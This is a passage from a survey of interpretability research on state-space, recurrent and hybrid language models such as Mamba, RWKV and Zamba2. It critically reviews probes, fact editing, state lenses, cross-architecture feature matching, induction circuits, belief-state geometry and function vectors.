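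The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show results for a separate test, anomaly detection. Paulo and colleagues combined the probe outputs from all layers, recorded their normal pattern on easy Alice questions, and used the distance from that pattern to tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones.

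| Probing method | Truth, Mamba | Truth, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
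| Contrastive clustering (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Two of these values are averages of the task-by-task results in the extended version. They differ from the values in the study's summary table, which are 0.52 for BTLM's contrast-pair probe and 0.82 for Mamba's anomaly score with discriminant analysis.

Mamba scores slightly higher than BTLM on truth and slightly lower on anomalies, but single tasks account for much of both gaps. With logistic regression, nearly half of Mamba's lead on truth comes from multiplication, where it scored 0.83 and BTLM scored 0.48. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.87 for Mamba and 0.85 for BTLM on the same task, so a linear probe could read the answer from BTLM's activations, but logistic regression found a direction that did not carry over from Alice to Bob. Most of Mamba's shortfall on anomalies with logistic regression comes from judging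 whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 0.60 and BTLM scored 1. With only one model of each kind, these gaps are weak evidence of a difference between architectures.

The probes also failed in similar cases on both models. On modular addition and squaring, most probes scored close to 0.5 on both. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, fell to 0.54 on both when its training data mixed all the contexts.

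On most tasks, Mamba meets the information criterion about as well as BTLM does. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, both models do fairly well on accuracy. They do poorly on uniformity, because the same decoding method works for sentiment but fails for squaring. Nobody edited the truth direction to see whether the answers changed, so whether the models use it remains untested. If they do use it, they aren't misrepresenting the truth when they answer Bob's questions falsely, because the internal marker is correct and the later layers handle it differently when Bob's name appears.

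### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

Research on factual knowledge had already gone beyond reading. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, copied activations from Mamba's run on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" into its run on the same prompt with Pelé as the subject. For each activation, they measured how far the copy restored the answer "basketball":

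$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}}(o) - p_{\text{Pelé}}(o)}{p_{\text{Jordan}}(o) - p_{\text{Pelé}}(o)}$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability of "basketball" in each run. A value of 0 means the copied activation made no difference, and 1 means it restored the answer completely.

Across 400 facts, two places stood out: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in GPT models. The components responsible differed more between architectures. In the transformer Pythia, the feed-forward layers act at the early place but not the late one. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, and Sharma and colleagues found no other part of it with the same specialised role.

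Sharma and colleagues edited facts in Mamba with ROME, a method developed for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. For example, to make a model identify Emmanuel Macron as the president of England, it takes the vector $k$ that reaches the matrix at the end of his name and computes an output $v$ that would produce that answer. It then adds a small correction $\Delta$ to the matrix so that $(W + \Delta)k \approx v$. They tried this on three matrices in each Mamba block. Edits to all three worked over a range of early to middle layers, and edits to the matrix that writes the block's output into the residual stream worked best.

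Editing gives better evidence about content than steering does, because the test is more specific. An edit fully succeeds only if the model gives the new answer even when the question is rephrased, and its answers about similar facts don't change. For example, it should still answer that Joe Biden is president of the United States. Editing also gives some evidence about use, since later layers must take in the new vector and produce the new answer. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in the edited matrix. Earlier research on transformers found that the best places to edit are not always the ones identified by copying activations.

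Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a linear function, estimated from five examples, could replace the computation that extracts a fact from a model's activation for the subject. The function gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia, so it was about equally limited in the two models.

Blocking the link between two tokens is simple in a transformer but harder in Mamba, because Mamba's short convolution spreads each token's information over the next three tokens before it reaches the state. When Sharma and colleagues subtracted one token's direct contribution to a later one, Mamba could often still use information from the earlier token, so they resorted to blocking a token's influence on all later tokens, which is much less precise.

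*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the recurrent update as a table of how strongly each token affects each later one, then sets single entries to zero. Across 672 facts, cutting the link from the subject to the final token in the later-middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", mattered in GPT-2's early layers and in Mamba's later ones.

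Endy and colleagues also found that cutting the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They do not explain why. A cut that improves the answer this much probably does something other than remove information. Because of the leak through the convolution, a cut with no effect also proves little. The method is most convincing when a cut does specific damage, as it does for the subject.

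### Better performance without content

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report an intervention that improves the performance of recurrent models. In a small Mamba model, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck because a measure of how information passes through the parameters spiked there. They selected 668 of the layer's 768 candidate components, mainly because their activity varied most across inputs, and tested each by setting it to zero. Zeroing any one of 435 components reduced next-token accuracy by at least 2%, while zeroing any one of another 155 made little difference. They then multiplied the first group by five and the second by two. Across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, this procedure raised performance by 8.27% on average.

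This is evidence that the components have causal influence, which is one part of the use criterion. It isn't evidence of content, because no step of the procedure tests what any component represents. Turning up the volume on a radio can make a speech easier to follow, but the volume knob doesn't represent anything in the speech. When Mohan and colleagues disturbed the selected components, Mamba got worse at all nine kinds of fact they tested, from capitals to record labels. The effect is too broad to tie any component to a particular fact.

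Even the causal claim is open to doubt. In a control on IFEval, a test of following instructions, Mamba scored 72.5% both with the chosen components amplified and with no intervention. Amplifying random components reduced the score to 67%. This shows that the selection avoids the harm caused by amplifying random components, but the unchanged score is hard to reconcile with the 17.5% improvement that the same study reports for Mamba on IFEval.

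### Reading the state itself

Most of the successes so far involve the residual stream. The truth probes and both lenses read it, the main steering experiments edited it, and the most effective fact edits changed what a block writes into it. These results show that methods for reading a residual stream work on other networks that have one, but they reveal much less about the part that makes Mamba and RWKV recurrent. Barez and colleagues still list as open questions how recurrent states store and update information, and how to trace causes from one update to the next.

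Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a lens for the state. Their starting point is the Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's trained matrix with an average of derivatives. For the state $s_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ and token $t$, they compute

$$J_l^s = E\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{l,t}}\right]$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the final layer's residual vectors over the current and later tokens. The matrix $J_l^s$ describes how a small change in the state would, on average, change what the network is about to output. Multiplying the state by it gives a vector that the network's own unembedding matrix can turn into words. Because the derivatives run through the network's own later computations, this lens comes closer than a trained probe to the way the network reads its state.

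Wang and Reid tested the state lens on questions with an unstated intermediate step. One prompt asks what lies across the northern border of the state that contains the Space Needle, without mentioning "Seattle". In Mamba-2, the state lens at layer 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned only at the end of the prompt. A residual-stream probe applied to that phrase could have missed it.

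The state lens recovered the intermediate concepts in Mamba-2 better than the residual lens on all six kinds of task. On multi-step questions, the state lens scored 0.557 out of 1, the residual lens 0.475, and a combination of the two 0.679. Shuffling the state's coordinates reduced the state lens's score to 0.021. However, when Mamba-2 correctly answered a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream but never entered the state lens's top 100.

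The recurrent state therefore meets the information criterion, and for some contents it does so better than the residual stream. It is harder to show that the model uses this information. When Wang and Reid pushed only the state of Mamba-2 towards a chosen word, such as "Brazil" in answer to "Name a country", the word entered the model's top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, and random changes of the same size never had this effect. But when they changed an intermediate concept, Mamba-2 gave the answer that follows from the new concept in only 2 of 90 trials, compared with 1 of 90 with no edit. Mamba-3 gave it in 16 of 90, but in none when they also edited its residual stream. Many of the failed edits, especially those that included the residual stream, made the model output the inserted concept itself instead of the answer that follows from it.

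They also deleted up to ten of the most prominent lens directions from the state at every token in the middle 33 layers of Mamba-2. The model still correctly answered all 37 questions it had answered correctly before. The same deletion in the residual stream left 22 correct, although removing other coordinates of similar variance did about as much damage. With those directions deleted from the state, Mamba-2 may have relied on copies of the information in the residual stream, or on parts of the state that the lens doesn't pick out.

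## Do different architectures form the same internal features?

When a probe or a lens works on both Mamba and a transformer, we learn that the tool carries over, but not that the two networks hold the same things inside, because the researcher decided in advance what to look for. Researchers can compare the networks more directly in two ways. They can let a tool find whatever features each pretrained model has, then match those features across models. Or they can calculate from the training data what a good predictor ought to represent, and check whether networks of different designs all represent it.

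### Matching features between models

Wang and colleagues matched features in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models learned from the same text collection and use the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer and ran a million tokens of text through both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched every layer of Mamba for the feature whose activity rose and fell most closely with it:

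$$\rho_i = \max_j \, \text{corr}(v_i, v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ lists the activity of Pythia's feature $i$ on each of the million tokens, and $v_j$ does the same for Mamba's feature $j$. The average of $\rho_i$ over all Pythia features was 0.681.

This number means little on its own, because factors other than architecture can also lower it. Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations produces somewhat different dictionaries, and so does retraining the network from a different random seed, which changes the activations somewhat. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search in cases where the architecture stayed the same.

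| Where they looked for matches to Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random dictionary | Below about 0.2 |

Changing the seed lowered the average by 0.081, and switching from a transformer to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.044. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia. The order was the same in models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the averages were 0.878, 0.847 and 0.792. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 4 of 12 in Pythia usually matched one around layer 8 of 24 in Mamba. Individual neurons matched much less closely, with best correlations averaging 0.291, so a researcher who compared only neurons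 would have concluded that the two models have little in common.

The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers as the second Pythia and so had twice as many candidate features. A bigger problem is that, although more than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, features with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. It isn't surprising that two networks which receive the same tokens both represent them. The random baseline doesn't address this, because it randomised the dictionary and not the network. A dictionary trained on an untrained Mamba would probably contain many single-token features too, which would make it a stricter baseline.

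For complex features, the correlations are lower and harder to interpret. Two features for the phrase "more or less" correlated at 0.83, while two that both respond to books and similar works reached only 0.355. Wang and colleagues suggest that complex features can share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples of it. They had GPT-4o rate the features' complexity, and the more complex ones had weaker matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia. Features whose best match fell below 0.2 mostly had no discernible meaning, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. This is partly a limit of the method, since correlations can be low both when features are different and when similar features respond most strongly to different examples.

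RWKV is recurrent, like Mamba, but its features had weaker matches, averaging 0.49 in Pythia and 0.55 in Mamba. Mamba's features averaged 0.74 in Pythia and 0.71 in RWKV, so Mamba was no closer to the other recurrent model than to the transformer. If the way a network stores earlier text determined its features, we would expect the two recurrent models to resemble each other most. Without a comparison between two RWKV models, it's unclear how much of the difference is due to architecture.

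Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared features from the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M, a smaller transformer. They recorded only whether each feature was active on each of 10 million Wikipedia tokens. They then scored pairs of features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best match in Pythia scored above 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's features met this threshold.

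This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. No feature had a match above 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold after seeing the scores. Two features that are active equally often and score 0.35 share only about half of their tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues also acknowledge that the study has no baseline, and chance could produce such scores if the features are active often enough. For example, two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would score about 0.38.

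The dictionaries also differed in size, with 32,768 features for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba. A larger dictionary offers more chances of a match, which could inflate the headline figure. A smaller one may combine unrelated patterns in one feature. One Mamba feature responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while its match in Pythia responded only to the timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba merges such patterns because its fixed-size state has limited room. They concede that the small dictionary could also have caused the merging, which weakens this explanation. Their autoencoder also took its input from the residual stream, not the state.

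So correlated activity supports at most Harding's information criterion. Neither comparison edited the matched features to test whether the models use them, or examined what Mamba keeps in its recurrent state.

### How Mamba copies from earlier text

Researchers have intervened on Mamba's internals for a few simple tasks, including induction. If a text has mentioned "Ada Quill" and "Ada" appears again, a language model should predict "Quill". In a transformer, two attention heads do this together. The first records at "Quill" that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the other head finds the position with that record and copies "Quill" from it.

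Wang and colleagues traced induction in Mamba-130M with path patching, a form of activation replacement that lets the change spread only along chosen routes. They used random sequences in which a token A is followed by B, and A returns 8 to 128 tokens later. At layer 17, they replaced the state just before the second A with its value from a run where another token stood in B's place. This lowered the logit of B (its score before conversion into a probability) by 8 to 10 points. The same replacement at any other layer lowered it by at most slightly more than 2 points.

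They then looked for the point at which B enters the state of layer 17. Replacing what goes into the state at B had almost no effect, but replacing what goes in at the next token lowered the logit by 9 to 17 points. By then, the short convolution has combined A and B, and the pair enters the state together, one token late. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern and don't know why it develops. The architecture doesn't require the delay, since the convolution already covers both tokens when Mamba processes B.

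A researcher who expects Mamba to store information where a transformer does can therefore miss it. This almost happened to Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models of seven designs on associative recall, where the input is a list of keys and values followed by one of the keys. For example, the right answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is "3", though the actual lists had 32 pairs. They replaced the relevant key in the list with another token, which made the right answer very unlikely. They then restored one token's original activation at the input to the second layer and checked whether this made the right answer likely again.

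If a model works like a transformer, restoring the activation at the value ("3") should be enough, because the first layer has recorded the key there. The table shows the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and DeltaNet is another recurrent network.

| Model | No change | Key replaced | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final token |
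|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Mamba fails this test, but Arora and colleagues concluded that it does perform induction. In the test, its first layer seems to fetch the answer in a single step, and restoring activations at the value doesn't help. They then restored activations inside the layer, right after the convolution. In 9 of the 10 Mamba models that had learned the task to any real degree, the convolution had moved the information about the key past the value to the next key, which is "F" in the example. They took this as evidence that Mamba first joins the key to the value and then looks the pair up.

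This conclusion depends on how we define induction. Mamba fails a definition that requires the value's position to store the key, but passes one that requires only that a model join the pair first and look it up later. The second definition seems better, since the answer is the same whichever token holds the pair. But it is easier to satisfy, and a researcher who keeps looking in new places after each failure is more likely to find something eventually.

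The off-by-one pattern seems to come from the convolution, not from recurrence. When Arora and colleagues shrank the convolution to cover only the current token, Mamba could no longer learn associative recall. They also built a task in which the distance between key and value varies, as it does in ordinary language. To say who ate the chicken after "John had some chicken and Mary had pork", for example, a model must link words that aren't adjacent. On this task, the widest Mamba gave the right answer a probability of 93.4% even without a convolution, slightly more than Based. Restoring the activation at the value now brought back most of the performance, as in a transformer. So a difference between Mamba and a transformer can come from a small component that a designer could add to either, rather than from recurrence or attention.

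The same delay appears in the pretrained 370-million-parameter model studied in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The model has to complete texts such as "Ann, Tom and Eve went to the shop. Eve and Ann gave a book to", where the answer is "Tom". Transformers solve a two-name version of this task with attention heads that *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) calls name mover heads. At the final token, these heads attend mainly to the name that occurs only once and copy it.

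Mamba has no such heads, but one of its 48 layers, layer 39, seems to perform much of their function. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked every layer from passing prompt-specific information between tokens, then reconnected the layers one at a time, choosing the most helpful one each time, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first one they reconnected. Its convolution shifts each name one position forward before the name enters the state, and the layer writes its result at the final token, as the name mover heads do.

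Their best evidence comes from swapping names. For each name, they averaged what enters the state of layer 39 one token after the name. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for a different one. In more than 95% of cases, this made the model favour the answer that fits the new name. The swap shows that the model uses this information, because later parts of the model act on the change. It also gives some evidence about content, because each name's average pushes the model towards that specific name. Finally, it shows what misrepresentation would look like here, since after the swap the state marks a name that isn't in the text and the model answers as if it were.

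The averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they didn't work well in place of a name's second mention. Mamba seems to encode a repeated name differently, which would help with a task where the answer is the name that isn't repeated. The study covers one model, a few sentence patterns and single-token names, and leaves most of the other layers unexplained. For these names, though, it provides evidence that the model uses the representation, which the feature comparisons don't provide.

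### Belief states

All of this research starts from trained networks and works backwards, but it is also possible to start from the data. Suppose a machine has three hidden states. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, and then prints a letter. State 1 prints A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 prints B with probability 0.85, state 3 prints C with probability 0.85, and each prints its other two letters with probability 0.075. A machine of this kind is a hidden Markov model, and this one is called Mess3.

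An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the letters can't be sure which state the machine is in. The best the observer can do is to keep a belief state $\eta$, a list of three probabilities, and update it after each letter $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and printing $x$. For example, $T^{(A)}_{11}$ is $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$. The $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

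At the start, each state has a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The machine may change state before it prints the second letter, so the probabilities shift to about (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If the second letter is B, multiplying these by each state's chance of printing B gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and rescaling gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 is still more likely than state 3 because of the earlier A. If the letters had come in the order B, A, the result would have been (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

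Because the three probabilities sum to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. If we plot the belief states for all possible sequences of letters, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The calculation involves no neural network, so the prediction doesn't favour any architecture.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3. The training data contained only letters, not the hidden states or the probabilities. For every possible input, they recorded the 64 numbers $a$ in the final layer's residual stream and calculated the correct belief state $b$. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that best satisfy $b \approx Wa + c$. The plotted values of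 $Wa + c$ formed the fractal.

Shai and colleagues ran several controls because a regression with 64 input variables might produce an attractive pattern by chance. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, it also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. So the activations carry information about the belief state, and the fractal is not an artifact of the regression.

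A network trained to predict the next letter must carry information about that letter, which in Mess3 is closely related to the belief state. This alone might explain why the network appears to represent belief states. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a good predictor has to remember it to predict the third. The transformer did retain information that mattered only for later predictions. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%.

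In this second experiment, the regression failed on each layer alone and worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers. A probe on one layer can therefore miss information even in a transformer. The encoding also doesn't have to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that does the same task as well as any network could but doesn't encode the belief states linearly, so a linear probe would do badly on it.

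### One geometry, four architectures

Shai and colleagues expected other architectures to show the same geometry. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested this in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained a transformer and three recurrent networks on Mess3 and three more unusual processes. The recurrent networks were an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a plain recurrent network without gates. Each of the four networks had four layers of 64 units.

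No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate the other three processes, but a model whose belief state is a point in a continuous space with only a few dimensions can. For one process, the Bloch Walk, that space is a disc, and the mathematics is the same as for a single quantum bit. "Quantum" refers only to this mathematics, since the networks run on ordinary computers. These processes are a harder test because the theory predicts shapes that a researcher would be unlikely to look for otherwise.

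The predicted shapes appeared in all four architectures. Riechers and colleagues also compared the theoretical angles between belief states with the angles in the transformer and the LSTM after the regression. The angles agreed almost perfectly on the processes they examined this way, with $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00. When they used a 64-state approximation of the Bloch Walk as the target instead, $R^2$ fell to between 0.42 and 0.56. Networks with random weights fitted the predicted shapes much worse than trained ones, which shows that the match comes from training and not merely from receiving the same tokens. The feature comparison by Wang and colleagues did not include this control.

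In the plain recurrent network and the GRU, a layer's output at each token is also the memory it carries forward to the next, so the regression is applied to the memory itself. This fills part of the gap left by the dictionaries, which were applied only to Mamba's residual stream. But neither study of belief states tested Mamba, and the networks and processes are tiny. Riechers and colleagues used sequences of 8 tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that for natural language the belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it in a way the theory doesn't yet specify.

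"The same geometry" also means only that each network contains the belief state in a form that a linear function can extract. Riechers and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each network, which reduced 256 numbers (64 from each of four layers) to a handful of coordinates. The networks could differ in everything the regressions discarded.

In the recurrent networks, part of this result follows from good performance. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. So a recurrent network that predicts well already meets the information criterion, and the regression adds only that the format is linear. The network must also use its state somehow, since it has no other record of earlier letters, but we don't know whether it uses the particular coordinates that the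 regression found. A transformer can go back to earlier tokens through attention, so it is less obvious that its activations must contain the information.

Different architectures also compute the belief state in different ways. The update rule works through the letters in order, which suits a recurrent network. An attention layer instead adds up contributions from all earlier letters at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the best belief state that such a sum can produce. This state is the belief before any letters plus a correction for each letter, calculated independently of the other letters.

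For the letters A and B in the example above, this sum is (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Probabilities can't be negative, so the feed-forward layer has to correct the result. Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in single-layer transformers. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct one in the way their equations predict, and the feed-forward layer then brought them into line with the correct one. Whether a transformer appears to form the same features as another architecture can therefore depend on whether the researcher examines its activations before or after the feed-forward layer.

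What these activations represent is also less clear than the term "belief state" suggests. Infinitely many hidden machines could print the same text, and the network receives only the text. Riechers and colleagues note that each point also corresponds to a set of probabilities for everything that might come next. So we could say that the network represents either which state the machine is in or what the machine will print. Both descriptions fit Mess3, but the Bloch Walk has no finite set of hidden states to represent, so the second description covers more cases. It would probably also do better on Shea's theory, because it directly explains why the network predicts well.

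Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the transformer uses its belief states to carry out updates, and Riechers and colleagues' evidence also comes from regression. The theory predicts exact probabilities, which makes a good test possible. After the sequence AB, the next letter should be A, B or C with probabilities of about 35%, 50% and 15%. After BA, the first two figures swap. An experimenter could run a network on AB, move its activations to the point that the regression assigns to BA, and check whether the predictions change to about 50%, 35% and 15%.

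Even if every network passed this test, the same triangle could have different roles in different architectures, and editing it would have different effects. In a plain recurrent network, the edited activations are also the memory, so predictions for later letters should change too. In a transformer, an edit to the final layer's output can affect only the prediction at that token, because later tokens use keys and values computed earlier in the network.

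## Do the tests carry over to hybrid, diffusion and looped models?

Hybrid, diffusion and looped language models all have attention layers and a residual stream, so most of the usual tools run on them without errors. But the results can be misleading, because the tools often assume that attention heads are the units worth testing or that each layer runs once per token, and each of these designs violates at least one such assumption.

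### Function vectors

A language model given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" will usually continue with "Lima". It infers the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In transformers, a few attention heads seem to carry information about the task. Researchers can average such a head's output over many prompts for the same task to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, such as "Peru:", makes the model more likely to name the capital. The function vector is a good candidate for a representation in the strict sense because it has a vehicle (the head's output), a content (the task) and an effect on later layers.

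Wang, Tse and Zhu looked for function vectors in six models: the transformers Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the state-space models Mamba-1.4B and Mamba-2-1.3B, and the hybrids Hymba-1.5B and Zamba2-1.2B. In 17 of their datasets, the task is to give something the model may have already learned, such as a capital, an antonym or a translation. In another 16, the task is to classify a text in the prompt, for example as hate speech or not.

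For head $j$ in layer $l$, they averaged the output at the last token over prompts with ten correct examples of task $t$, which gave $\bar a^t_{lj}$. They then took prompts $\tilde p$ with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and put the average in place of the head's real output. The average indirect effect is the resulting rise in the score of the right answer $y$, averaged over prompts and tasks:

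$$\text{AIE}_{lj} = E_t\, E_{\tilde p}\big[\, f_y(\tilde p;\ a_{lj} \to \bar a^t_{lj}) - f_y(\tilde p)\,\big]$$

Here $f_y$ is the model's score for $y$, the arrow marks the replacement, and $E_t$ and $E_{\tilde p}$ are averages over the tasks and over each task's prompts. The formula applies to heads, but state-space layers have no attention heads, so Wang, Tse and Zhu treated state-space heads as equivalents. Mamba-2 splits each layer into many such heads. Since Mamba doesn't split its layers, they counted each whole layer as one head.

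They tested the top 2–20% of heads by steering and ablation. To steer, they gave the model no examples and added each head's average to its output at the last token. To ablate, they replaced each head's output with its mean over all datasets of the same kind, which should remove whatever is specific to one task.

In both hybrids, steering worked mainly through the attention heads. On the tasks that draw on stored knowledge, steering the attention heads alone helped considerably, while steering the state-space heads alone helped only slightly. On the tasks about a text in the prompt, steering the state-space heads made both hybrids worse. The state-space heads did contribute in Hymba, which did better with both kinds of head steered than with the attention heads alone.

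Head size could explain part of this. Zamba2-1.2B has 2,368 Mamba-2 heads and 192 attention heads, so one Mamba-2 head may be too small a part of the model to matter. But attention still dominates in Hymba, where the whole recurrent half of a layer counts as one head, compared with 25 attention heads.

The result seems to conflict with what Afendulev and colleagues found in two other hybrids, where the recurrent state carried an instruction to answer in French. Both could be right, because Wang, Tse and Zhu measured what each head writes at the last token, while Afendulev and colleagues swapped everything a memory had carried forward from the context. Choosing a language is also a different kind of task from matching countries to capitals.

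### Why does steering fail in Mamba-2?

Steering with function vectors worked in Mamba but had little effect in Mamba-2. Yet Mamba-2 does learn from examples. In one test, Wang, Tse and Zhu consistently swapped the labels, so that the model had to answer "non-hate" where it would normally answer "hate". Mamba-2 did better with examples than without, and it improved as the number of examples grew. Ablating its top heads also hurt it about as much as it hurt the other models.

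Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that Mamba-2 uses its heads for other purposes and learns the task by another mechanism. They suggest that each head is too small to hold a task. Their conclusion fits the ablation result. If a head retrieved "Peru" from the prompt, removing it would hurt the model's performance, but its average output over many prompts would contain no information about capitals.

Alternatively, the model may represent the task somewhere the test didn't cover. A state-space head's output at the last token contains only the information read from the state at that token. The task could be in the state without appearing in the average readout, or it could be spread over more heads than the experimenters steered.

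An experiment on the state could separate these explanations. We could average Mamba-2's state over many prompts with examples of capitals, then add that average to its state on a prompt without examples. If Mamba-2 then named capitals, and an average from currency prompts made it name currencies, its state would contain something very like a function vector. If the averages failed in Mamba-2 but worked in Mamba, the case for a different mechanism would be much stronger. Copying the entire state from a single capitals prompt into a currency prompt, just before "Peru:", would prove little. The answer would almost certainly change from "sol" to "Lima", because the state is Mamba-2's only record of the examples, apart from the last few tokens in its convolutions.

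### Retrieval heads

Testing heads one at a time can work in recurrent models. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found this for retrieval. For example, a prompt might contain the line "scallops:84" among many similar ones and end with a request for the value of "scallops". In a transformer, a gather head collects the content of each line at its line break. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head finds the line break that matches the request and takes the value from it.

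The same mechanism matters for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because the model has to find the letter that goes with its answer. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers, with one gather head and one aggregate head in the last two layers. This model scored 66.3% on MMLU. It scored 24.4% without the gather head and 25.6% without the aggregate head, both close to chance.

To look for the mechanism in recurrent models, they used the same kind of table of influences between tokens as Endy and colleagues, in place of an attention pattern. In Falcon-Mamba-7B (a Mamba model) and Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model), they kept only the suspected heads in the last two layers of the shortened model. They then blocked every influence that gathering and aggregating wouldn't need. MMLU accuracy stayed at the level of the unmodified models, so the heads and influences they kept were sufficient.

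However, the recurrent models seem to spread the work over more heads. Bick and colleagues ranked heads by how much each contributed to looking up dictionary entries, then disabled the top ones (only attention heads in Zamba2). The table shows the resulting MMLU scores, in percent.

| Model | None disabled | 10 heads | 20 heads | 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 68.1 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
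| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Llamba-3B (Mamba-2) | 52.5 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 65.1 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 |

Llamba-8B's score barely changes, which Bick and colleagues attribute to many weak heads that overlap in function. Removing the first ten heads lowers the smaller Llamba model's score by ten points, so the redundancy isn't a fixed property of Mamba-2. Llamba-8B did get worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where its perplexity rose by 82%.

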